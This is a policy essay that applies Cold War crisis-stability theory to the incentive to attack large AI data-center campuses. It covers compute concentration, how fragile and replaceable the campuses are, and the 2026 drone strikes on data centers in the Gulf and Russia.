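# Crisis stability and the incentive to attack concentrated, vulnerable AI compute

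## What makes a state strike first in a crisis?

Crisis stability is the condition in which no side in a crisis gains by attacking first. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s, when they feared that bombers on open airfields would tempt an enemy to destroy them before they could take off. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar worry. The most capable AI systems depend on compute, meaning specialized chips and the buildings, power and cooling that run them. Companies concentrate much of this compute on campuses with one or more large data centers, and the biggest campuses draw about as much electricity as a city. Campuses cannot move and are easy to see from above. If governments come to regard AI as a source of military power, a rival might have a reason to attack these campuses at the start of a war, or well before one, to stop an opponent from pulling ahead.

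An AI model begins with a training run, in which many thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights hold everything the model has learned, and its owner can copy them to another site like any other file. Using the finished model is called inference. Each answer or task takes only a little chip time, but serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents at once takes compute on the same scale as training. An attack on a campus could therefore delay the next model by interrupting a training run. It could also deprive the owner of existing models, unless other sites have the chips to run them.

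### Forces that survive an attack

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) makes the central claim that deterrence depends on the forces a country would have left after an attack. The forces it has beforehand prove little, since one old bomb from one obsolete bomber might destroy many modern aircraft on the ground. Strategists now call the ability to retaliate effectively after an attack second-strike capability. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, thought it wrong and dangerous to believe, as most Western commentators did in the late 1950s, that nuclear weapons had made a general war close to impossible because each side could destroy the other.

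The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to make aggression folly, even for a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if each bomber were at a separate site, in a shelter that could withstand almost anything short of a direct hit, the chance that one would survive an attack that large was about one in a million.

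The essay drew on several years of work on where to locate airfields. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) studied where the United States should base its bombers between 1956 and 1961. The Air Force had planned to keep most of about 1,600 medium bombers at home in peacetime and send them to about 70 overseas bases once war began. Being close to Soviet targets saved fuel and tanker aircraft, but it also exposed the bombers to a much heavier Soviet attack with very little warning.

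The team compared four arrangements for the bombers: fighting from forward bases overseas, fighting from overseas bases further back, flying from the United States with refueling in the air, and flying from the United States with brief stops abroad to refuel on the ground. Refueling in the air protected the aircraft but used up the budget. A summer campaign against Soviet industry would have cost more than three times as much with air refueling as with ground refueling. The team preferred the brief stops because the bombers would spend only a small fraction of their time on exposed airfields.

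Even at home bases, the bombers' survival depended on warning. The study estimated that if the Soviet Union attacked with 120 bombs and adequate warning did not arrive, the United States would lose 75 to 85 percent of its medium bombers. With adequate warning and time to fly the aircraft away, the same force would lose less than 20 percent.

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) argued that an enemy facing a large but unprotected bomber force could win by striking first but not otherwise, so the force would invite the attack it was built to prevent. RAND estimated that protection would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on the bombers and their defense.

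Survival was in any case only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter set for a retaliatory force:

1. It must operate in peacetime for years on end, at a bearable cost and without serious accidents. Scattered forces on high alert do poorly here.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack. Missile submarines have a great advantage, since they move and hide.
3. Its leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. Submarines and airborne bombers have more trouble with this than fixed bases do, because an enemy can jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centers.
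4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission, which was the problem that had made overseas bases attractive to begin with.
5. It must get past the enemy's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. It must destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. Wohlstetter reckoned that five half-megaton weapons could be expected to kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000. Blast shelters would raise the number to about 60, and deep rock shelters might raise it above a thousand.

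A force that clears five of these hurdles but fails at one does not deter, and a sensible enemy will look for the one it fails. The hurdles also interact, because money spent on survival leaves fewer weapons to get through the enemy's defenses. This made Wohlstetter wary of relying on any single remedy, including dispersal. Some dispersal was essential, but a squadron of heavy bombers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it if it was unprotected. Even allowing for misses, the cost ratio favored the attacker by at least ten to one.

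A vulnerable force does not lead to war by itself. Wohlstetter treated deterrence as a government's comparison of the risk of attacking with the risk of holding back. Holding back is safe in an ordinary year, but it looks less safe to leaders who are losing a war on their borders, watching allies revolt, or expecting an imminent attack from the other side.

### How fear on one side feeds fear on the other

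Both sides can hold that last belief at once. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined whether two such fears make each other worse. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

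Schelling turned the scene into a small game. Let peace be worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack be worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. As long as *h* is below 1, both sides like peace best. Now suppose that one side sees a probability *p* that the other will attack anyway, through irrationality, accident or a hidden preference for war. The two choices then have these values:

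- Waiting is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph*.
- Attacking is worth (1 − *p*)*h*, because if both attack the result is 0.

Attacking becomes the better choice when *p* is greater than 1 − *h*.

In Schelling's example, *h* is 0.5, so each side holds back unless it thinks the other is more likely than not to attack. If each sees a 20 percent chance of attack, both hold back. If one side sees an 80 percent chance, it attacks. The other side would have preferred peace, but it foresees the attack and so attacks too. Vulnerability raises *h*. When a surprise attack can destroy most of what matters and *h* rises to 0.9, a side will attack if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the other will.

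Summaries of Schelling often omit his model's result that fear does not build on fear between two calculating players who both know the basic probabilities. If one of those probabilities is high enough to make either player attack, both do. Otherwise, repeated reasoning about what the other thinks adds no incentive to attack. Schelling had to change the assumptions to get a spiral of fear. It appears if the players act from nerves, each growing jumpier as the other does. It can also appear if a divided leadership decides by vote, or if wholly rational governments rely on imperfect warning systems.

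A warning system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and at a given level of spending, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will set its system to react to weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its opponent good reason to react to weaker evidence as well. This version of the spiral requires fallible warning and leaders who believe they must act on it before they can check it. Anyone who applies Schelling's argument to a new technology has to show that both conditions hold there.

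In the same model, a state can make itself safer by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise the other, because if an attacker achieves surprise only with probability *Q*, the danger point rises from 1 − *h* to 1 − *Qh*. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

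### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategists usually divide strategic stability into crisis stability, the absence of incentives to strike first, and arms-race stability, the absence of incentives to build up forces. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still uses this division as its baseline and notes that it closely follows a joint Soviet–American statement on arms negotiations. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) prefers a narrower definition, under which a crisis is stable if neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. A first strike with some other motive may be just as terrible, but it falls outside this definition.

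Acton also argues that the two halves are the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its forces can use them within minutes or put them on alert within hours. In August 1978, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases, and then dispersed aircraft from them, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Over months, a state can redeploy its forces. Acton thinks Nikita Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because of the discovery that Washington had examined plans for a first strike the summer before. Over years, a state can build more weapons, which a rival may see as a threat. Scholars call this pattern a security dilemma.

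A crisis can be more stable when two rivals have equally large arsenals than when they have equally small ones. Schelling imagined a country that can deter an attack only if at least 100 of its missiles would survive, and an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. The attacker must fire just over 200 missiles if the defender has 200, more than 800 if it has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. Schelling warned that the example was too simple to justify arms races, but it shows that disarmament and stability are separate goals.

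This approach has had critics since the Cold War. In 1988 Wohlstetter himself, writing with Stephen Prowse, rejected the idea that countries attack each other mainly because they mistakenly fear being attacked. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, supports this criticism with history. Pearl Harbor, the early theorists' model of an attack that comes without warning, followed months of American demands on Japan that all sides understood made war very likely. Most historians now see deliberate political choices behind the war that began in the crisis of July 1914, which those theorists thought mobilization timetables had started against everyone's wishes. Acton accepts that politics drives most conflicts but replies that defenders of the concept never claimed otherwise. They were concerned with the moment when relations have already collapsed,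 for whatever reason, and leaders are deciding whether they can risk waiting.

That reply seems right, but it leaves a modest theory, in which exposed forces can turn a grave crisis into a war. The theory does little to predict how often grave crises will occur. Cold War analysts built elaborate models of first-strike incentives from the hardness of missile silos and the accuracy of warheads. Acton thinks low incentives, as measured by these models, are necessary but not sufficient for a stable crisis, because the models leave out panic, bad advice and misread signals.

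### Preemptive and preventive attack

A state may strike first because it believes the other side is about to attack. Such an attack is called preemptive. In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. On June 5 Israel's air force attacked Egyptian airfields and within hours destroyed most of the Egyptian air force, much of it parked in the open. Historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. Preemption is dangerous partly because it depends on what the attacker believes, which may be wrong.

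A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though it expects no attack now. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun to operate. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, but Israel's government feared that it would have one within several years, by which time an attack would be far riskier.

Preemption and prevention call for different remedies. A state can reduce a rival's fear of imminent attack, which drives preemption, by showing that it is not preparing to attack and by making its own forces hard enough to destroy that neither side gains from striking first. Honest reassurance about present intentions does much less against prevention, because the attacker fears what its rival will be able to do later, perhaps under other leaders. A preemptive attacker also thinks it has hours or days to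 act, while a preventive attacker can choose when to strike and feels pressure mainly when an opportunity is about to close, as when a reactor is about to be fueled.

Survivable forces matter in both cases. In a 1956 study, RAND observed that even a country planning a preventive war would need protected bombers, to keep the enemy from striking while that country prepared. RAND also doubted that the United States could rely on preemption, because a democracy makes big decisions slowly, after wide consultation, and might lose the surprise that preemption requires.

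### Exposed cities, protected weapons

Schelling wrote that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons before people, a conclusion that other strategists of this period shared and many people found perverse. Two hundred bombers that an enemy cannot reach may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving. A defense that saved Chicago half the time would give its residents little comfort, but one that reliably saved a large fraction of the bombers could deter the attack. Schelling added that Americans might even welcome Soviet missile submarines they could not find, because a Soviet Union confident that it could strike back would have less reason to fire early.

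Cold War strategists also argued that cities should remain exposed. Schelling compared the balance of terror to the old custom of exchanging hostages, in which each side guaranteed its good behavior by leaving something precious in the other's power. Retaliation deters only if it will both arrive and hurt, which requires protected weapons and exposed cities. If one side could shield its population, it might believe that it could start a war and survive the retaliation. Such arguments lay behind the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited defenses against ballistic missiles. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* notes that Soviet officials found the reasoning bizarre, and that the United States never fully followed it, since its promise to defend Western Europe seemed to require some ability to strike first.

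Whether protecting an AI data center makes a crisis more stable depends on what the data center is used for. If its chips guide weapons, or do work a country would need to keep fighting, it resembles the bombers of 1954. Leaving it exposed invites attack, and protecting it should calm both sides. If it is mainly a valuable civilian asset, it resembles a city held hostage. Its exposure gives the owner a reason for restraint, and protecting it could free the owner to take greater risks.

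Data centers do not closely resemble either bombers or cities as targets. A data center cannot fire back, and the United States and China would keep their nuclear forces even if every data center on their soil were destroyed. Such an attack would not disarm either country the way Wohlstetter feared a surprise attack on the bombers would, at least until AI becomes essential to commanding nuclear forces or finding the enemy's. A training run is even harder to classify. It adds nothing to a country's strength this week but may add a great deal next year, so it resembles the reactor at Osirak more than it does the bombers or the cities.

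## How concentrated and how replaceable is frontier AI compute?

A rival has more reason to attack compute if a few attacks would destroy a large share of it, and if the owner would need years to replace the loss. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, produces the most detailed public figures on how concentrated compute is. It tracks 99 large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates how much power each can supply to its computing equipment.

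The largest AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, can supply an estimated 1,246 megawatts. The next largest are New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses (1,037 megawatts), OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene (824), Meta's Prometheus (676) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order changes from month to month. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. Epoch expects only about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates also leave out cooling and other overhead, which add another 20 to 50 percent.

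Megawatts are an imperfect measure of compute because newer chips do more work per watt. Researchers also use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would match a site's performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the first Colossus campus had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, or 150 megawatts per 100,000 chips. Server specifications give nearly the same figure. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which comes to about 145 megawatts per 100,000 chips. Colossus 2 has roughly four times the power that the first Colossus had in March 2025, but more than seven times the compute, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

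The 99 sites have a combined 15.7 gigawatts, and the five largest account for about 28 percent of that. But Epoch estimates that the sites it tracks hold only 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. If compute is roughly proportional to power, the five largest sites hold about 13 percent of the world total (range 8 to 22 percent), and the largest holds less than 4 percent.

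Frontier AI compute is less concentrated than the size of the campuses suggests, and its concentration does not seem to be rising quickly. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the same rate for the world's total AI compute since 2022.

The loss of one very large campus could badly delay a single developer's next model while barely reducing the country's total compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together probably had access to fewer than 4 million. A campus with a million or more can therefore be a large share of one company's compute. Renting from several owners gives developers only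 partial protection. Epoch's data show Anthropic using at least six campuses.

### How the United States, China and other countries compare

Customs records suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18 percent or so went to other countries.

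Other estimates for China differ mainly because they count different things. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total. The range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. Roughly 1 million of these are in data centers abroad, many in Southeast Asia, which Chinese companies use remotely. The remaining 1.8 million would be 9 percent of the world total, close to Epoch's customs figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at only a little over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but it counts chips they own and leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by then.

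China's campuses are also smaller. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 14 percent of Colossus 2's power but less than 6 percent of its compute. Huawei's chips do less computation per watt, so comparing sites by power alone overstates the compute at Chinese sites.

The United States therefore has far more compute to lose than China. More than a third of the compute China can use is in other countries, so attacking it would also mean attacking the host country. The American share may fall as construction spreads. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that North America had 64 percent of the power in proposals for new giant sites in the first half of 2026, down from 80 percent in 2025. The share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14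 to 21 percent. Some of the new sites will be in the Gulf, where attacks have already damaged data centers.

### Why companies build such large campuses

A large model is simplest to train at one big site because the chips have to exchange so much data. Each chip works on a small part of the data or of the model, and the chips must combine their results many thousands of times in a run before any of them can go on. If one connection is slow, all the chips wait. At two bytes per number, a model with a trillion weights produces about two terabytes of updates at each step, which a single 400-gigabit-per-second connection would need 40 seconds to carry. Inside a campus, thousands of short links share the load. Links between distant cities cost much more for the same capacity and add delay, though Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes growing interest in training across several campuses.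 Inference is easier to spread out because a single request needs only a few chips.

ChinaTalk argues that network delay probably prevents Chinese companies from using their rented compute for large training runs. That seems right for a run split among many rented sites, but delay between Beijing and a data center in Malaysia would barely slow a run kept inside that data center.

Electricity supply strongly influences where the campuses go. Many new American sites are near major power infrastructure and fiber lines in the Midwest and South. Getting power quickly matters more than getting it cheaply. Epoch estimates that a campus costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year costs about $530 million. If the servers have a useful life of five years, each year they wait for a grid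 connection wastes about $5 billion. Some builders therefore generate their own power at first and connect to the grid later. A company that has found a site with power and permits also has good reason to keep adding buildings there.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site Epoch expects by 2028, should reach about 2,263 megawatts.

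### Why a campus is fragile

Besides being fixed and visible, the largest campuses are so big that in late 2025 Epoch AI (2025) expected them soon to cover a fifth of the area of Manhattan. An attacker would have trouble destroying everything on a site that size but might not need to, because the chips are of little use if they lose electricity, cooling or their network links to one another and to the outside world. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so chips that lose their cooling have to shut down within minutes. Diesel generators can cover a power cut, but at the largest sites their total capacity is increasingly well below the campus's full load.

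Splitting a campus into separate buildings gives it some resilience. Epoch estimates that each building at Abilene can draw about 147 megawatts, roughly an eighth of the total, and the others could in principle keep running without it. But if a system that all the buildings share failed, the whole campus could stop with almost every chip intact. Restarting might then take only days, or many months if the repair required equipment that manufacturers build to order. An attack that stops a campus can therefore look the same on the first day as one that destroys it, even though their effects a year later are very different.

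### What survives, and what the owner has to rebuild

A model's weights survive the loss of a data center if copies are kept elsewhere, and a trillion weights fit on a single large drive. Developers also save the state of a training run at regular intervals so that they can resume it after a failure. Computing capacity, however, cannot be copied. A developer that still has its weights but has lost half its chips can serve fewer users and run fewer agents, and it must either finish the interrupted run more slowly or take chips from other work.

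The quickest replacement would be compute that already exists. Most AI chips belong to companies other than the leading developers, and in an emergency a government could direct some of them to whoever had lost a campus. This would be awkward because the chips are scattered over many sites, other customers are using them, and software written for one maker's chips often needs changes before it runs well on another's.

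Enough new chips are made to replace those lost in an attack on even the largest campuses, at least for American companies in peacetime. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year were new. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sales in 2026 should exceed 30 million, or about 8 million in an average quarter, while the five largest campuses together hold just under 5 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than Colossus 2 holds. But other buyers have already ordered these chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under increasing strain. A company that lost its campus would therefore have to wait for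 replacements unless a government gave its order priority.

Buildings and power equipment take longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which draws on Epoch's data, reports that data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. The fastest builders can open a first stage sooner. Epoch's record of Colossus 2 begins in February 2025 with no chips running and shows 280,000 H100-equivalents by October. Large power transformers can be the slowest item to get, since manufacturers make them to order and buyers in recent years have often waited two years or more. An owner whose grid connection survived could probably rebuild much faster than one who also had to replace the connection. All these times are from peacetime, so they don't include delays from attacks on the new site or from military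 demand for electrical equipment.

At the recent pace, the compute of the largest campus grows more than tenfold in two years, so a developer that spent two years rebuilding exactly what it had lost would return far behind its competitors. The same growth would help the country as a whole, because new campuses elsewhere would soon make up for the lost one.

This reasoning assumes that Taiwan's factories keep working. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. China has its own chipmakers, but Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. In a limited clash that spared Taiwan, the United States could therefore replace lost compute much faster than China could. A war over Taiwan might stop the factories American companies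 depend on. The United States would then have trouble replacing chips too, which would make the surviving chips more valuable to their owners and more attractive as targets.

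## What have attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine shown?

In 2026, Iranian, Russian and Ukrainian forces damaged data centers in four countries. These attacks are better evidence of how data centers fare in a war than peacetime construction schedules. Most of the sites ran ordinary online services such as banking, email and taxi apps. A few also held supercomputers for training AI, but none was a frontier AI campus.

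### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at neighboring states that host American forces. On March 1, the drones damaged data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused a fire at one site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The next day, it confirmed that drones had directly struck two UAE sites and that a nearby strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The attacks damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Reuters described the UAE strike as the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS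 Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a downed drone, in which case Iran may not have been aiming at the site. But Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the site because it supported US military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iran had an obvious interest in presenting an accidental hit as deliberate, so the claim is weak evidence of what the drone was aimed at, though it does show that Iran wanted the world to see an American cloud site as a military target.

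Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again in late March. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, reports that another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes, and that Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets. The companies included Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not public, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Iran did not carry out the threat. It may have gained more by threatening the half-built campus than it would have by attacking it, because the owners and their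 government still have something to lose while the campus stands.

### Russia and Ukraine attack each other's data centers

By the autumn of 2026, Russia and Ukraine had been attacking each other's infrastructure for years, including power stations, refineries and, more recently, online retailers' warehouses. Russian forces had also been targeting Ukrainian data centers since mid-September, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports at least six damaged Ukrainian sites. A strike on September 23 disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Moscow said Ukraine's armed forces used the data centers.

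Ukraine replied in October with attacks on Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine along with taxi, payment and cloud services. On October 8, drones started a fire at its data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and the company shut the site down. On October 9, drones knocked out several modules of its largest data center, in Kaluga, and on October 11 an attack forced a third, in Vladimir, to close. Yandex has six data centers in Russia. The three that Ukraine hit have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts and house all three supercomputers Yandex uses to train its AI models.

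Payments, email and taxi bookings failed across Russia. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also reported that glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes had problems and that customers in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, acknowledged the campaign and called it retaliation.

On October 14, Ukrainian drones hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its two leading AI developers, was building at Balakovo on the Volga. The attack on the city killed one person and damaged several residential buildings, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Sberbank confirmed the attack on the site and said its services were running normally. Four days later, Ukraine struck a data center in St. Petersburg that serves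 VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook.

### Services recovered faster than sites

Amazon warned in early March that recovery would be slow. At the end of April, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026), it still expected recovery to take several months and had suspended billing in the region. In September, six months after the attacks, AWS said it could not restore access to resources and data held only at two of the three sites. Most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports.

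Yandex's recovery followed a similar pattern on a shorter timescale. On the day of the third strike, the company said that search, maps, taxis and mail were coming back, though some functions were not. But a source in the Russian IT industry told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries of replacement equipment could take up to six months, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Most experts expect repairs to take months, if not years, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

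An email service can move to spare machines in another city because it needs little computing per user and its owner keeps copies of the data. Replacing a training cluster is much harder, especially in Russia. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which were released in 2020, and Western sanctions force Russian buyers to import even old chips through expensive, indirect routes.

The attacks might therefore have shown how AI compute survives in wartime, but neither Yandex nor Sberbank has said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers. The figures of several months or more are for data center equipment in general, under sanctions in one case and next to an unfinished war in the other.

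Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Yandex suffered because they had prepared for accidents but not for deliberate attacks. Cloud providers usually keep copies of data and spare capacity at several nearby data centers, on the assumption that a fire or power failure will stop only one at a time. But Iran damaged two AWS sites in the UAE at about the same time. Yandex had run drills for losing one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three in four days.

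National policies on where data is stored also made a difference. Fortune notes that Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage from Russian attacks. Russia requires companies to keep data in the country, in the name of digital sovereignty, so its companies had fewer alternatives.

Yandex had outages while Sberbank's service continued uninterrupted, but the Sberbank building that Ukraine hit was unfinished and served no customers. The contrast is therefore a weak basis for the lesson about protection that some Russian commentators drew from it.

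### How far the evidence applies to the largest AI campuses

The attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can easily disable an ordinary data center in a war between neighbors. Russia has one of the world's largest air defense networks, yet it failed to protect three important sites belonging to the same company, even after the first attack had given warning. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, attributed this to Russia having too few air defenses for its size.

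The effect of similar attacks on a gigawatt campus is less clear. Yandex's three sites together have less than a tenth of the power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center, and at Kaluga the drones disabled only part of a 63-megawatt site. The same damage would be a small loss on a campus many times larger, unless it stopped a system that all the buildings shared.

The attackers were also close to their targets. Iran and the UAE face each other across the Gulf, and western Russia is within range of Ukrainian drones. The Modern War Institute expects most American and Chinese data centers to stay within the two countries' borders, where they have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. To bomb a data center campus in Texas, a state would need much better weapons than Iran used in March, and it would be attacking the territory of a nuclear power. Ukraine has repeatedly struck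 Russia, which is also a nuclear power, but only after Russia invaded it.

### Why the attackers chose data centers

Fear of being struck first or overtaken does not explain these attacks well. Iran was already under attack, and it hit the Gulf monarchies to push the United States toward a ceasefire, according to Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy. The Modern War Institute adds that striking data centers let Iran punish important American companies and the local organizations that relied on them, while threatening further harm. Iran and Russia said that their targets served enemy forces, which would weaken civilian property's protection under the laws of war. If the claim was sincere, they were trying to weaken an enemy they were already fighting, as they might by bombing a radio station or a fuel depot.

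Ukraine's campaign is harder to classify. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, described the October strikes as apparently aimed at Russia's hopes of matching the United States and China in AI. This reading has some support, since the three Yandex sites held all of the company's supercomputers and the Balakovo site was due to host Russia's largest in 2027. That site was hit before it opened, as Iraq's Osirak reactor was when Israel attacked it.

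Setting back Russian AI seems unlikely to have been Ukraine's main aim. Zelensky said the strikes were retaliation, which fits their timing, soon after Russia's own strikes. The Yandex sites also ran payments and cloud services for much of the country, so Ukraine would have had good reason to hit them even if it cared nothing about AI. The VKontakte strike looks like part of a campaign against Russia's digital economy, alongside the strikes on refineries and warehouses. Some Ukrainian planners may have welcomed a setback to Russian AI, especially at Balakovo, but there is no public evidence that this was their main aim.

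Russia was not a frontier AI competitor. Sberbank estimates that Russian developers trail the world's leaders by up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university puts the gap at three to five years. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. Proposals to strike Chinese data centers have been published, but no state is known to have bombed a rival's data center to keep that rival from winning the race.

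All the attackers were also already at war. The prospect of starting a war is much of what restrains a government from bombing another country's data center, but these wars had already started for other reasons. So while the events of 2026 are good evidence of what a country will do during a war, they are quite weak evidence of what it would do in peacetime.

The attacks in Russia and Ukraine suggest that the threat of retaliation in kind does little to protect exposed data centers once a war is under way. It protected neither side's sites in this war. Russia had more to lose than Ukraine from an exchange of attacks on data centers, because it had a larger digital economy and had kept its data at home, but it attacked anyway. Perhaps Moscow underestimated how far Ukrainian drones could reach, or thought that Ukraine would attack Russian data centers sooner or later whatever Russia did.

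Governments have also become more open about such attacks. In March a strike on a major American company's data center was new. By October Ukraine's president was publicly defending attacks on data centers, and Russia's Defense Ministry was announcing its own, as reported in Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026). It is hard to know how much of a taboo existed before, since large data centers are new and few countries that own them have fought wars at home. Whatever restraint there was has weakened. Iran hit Amazon's data centers on the second day of its war, and in a future war commanders will probably consider data centers as targets from the start.

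### How owners, insurers and governments have responded

Companies have mostly told customers to spread their risks. AWS urged those in Bahrain and the UAE to move their work to other regions. Yandex advised its cloud customers not to rely only on switching between its own sites, and made agreements with three competitors to help them move. Antoniuk reports that Yandex also changed its terms of service so that it is not liable when drone strikes prevent it from meeting its obligations. Its customers would therefore bear more of the cost of another attack.

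Insurance for data centers in the Gulf has become more expensive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners must buy separate cover or carry the risk themselves. In Russia, companies expect server equipment and cloud services to cost more because computing capacity is scarce and the remaining sites need protection.

Investors have not abandoned the Gulf. A regional adviser quoted in The Nightly's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026) said that local investors were undeterred, while some international investors were going ahead and others were waiting. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, counts 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in the plans and national targets of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and argues that Iran tried and failed to scare investors away. That conclusion may be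 premature, because investors who have already signed contracts and started building have strong reasons to continue. Their willingness to commit to new campuses after this war will be better evidence.

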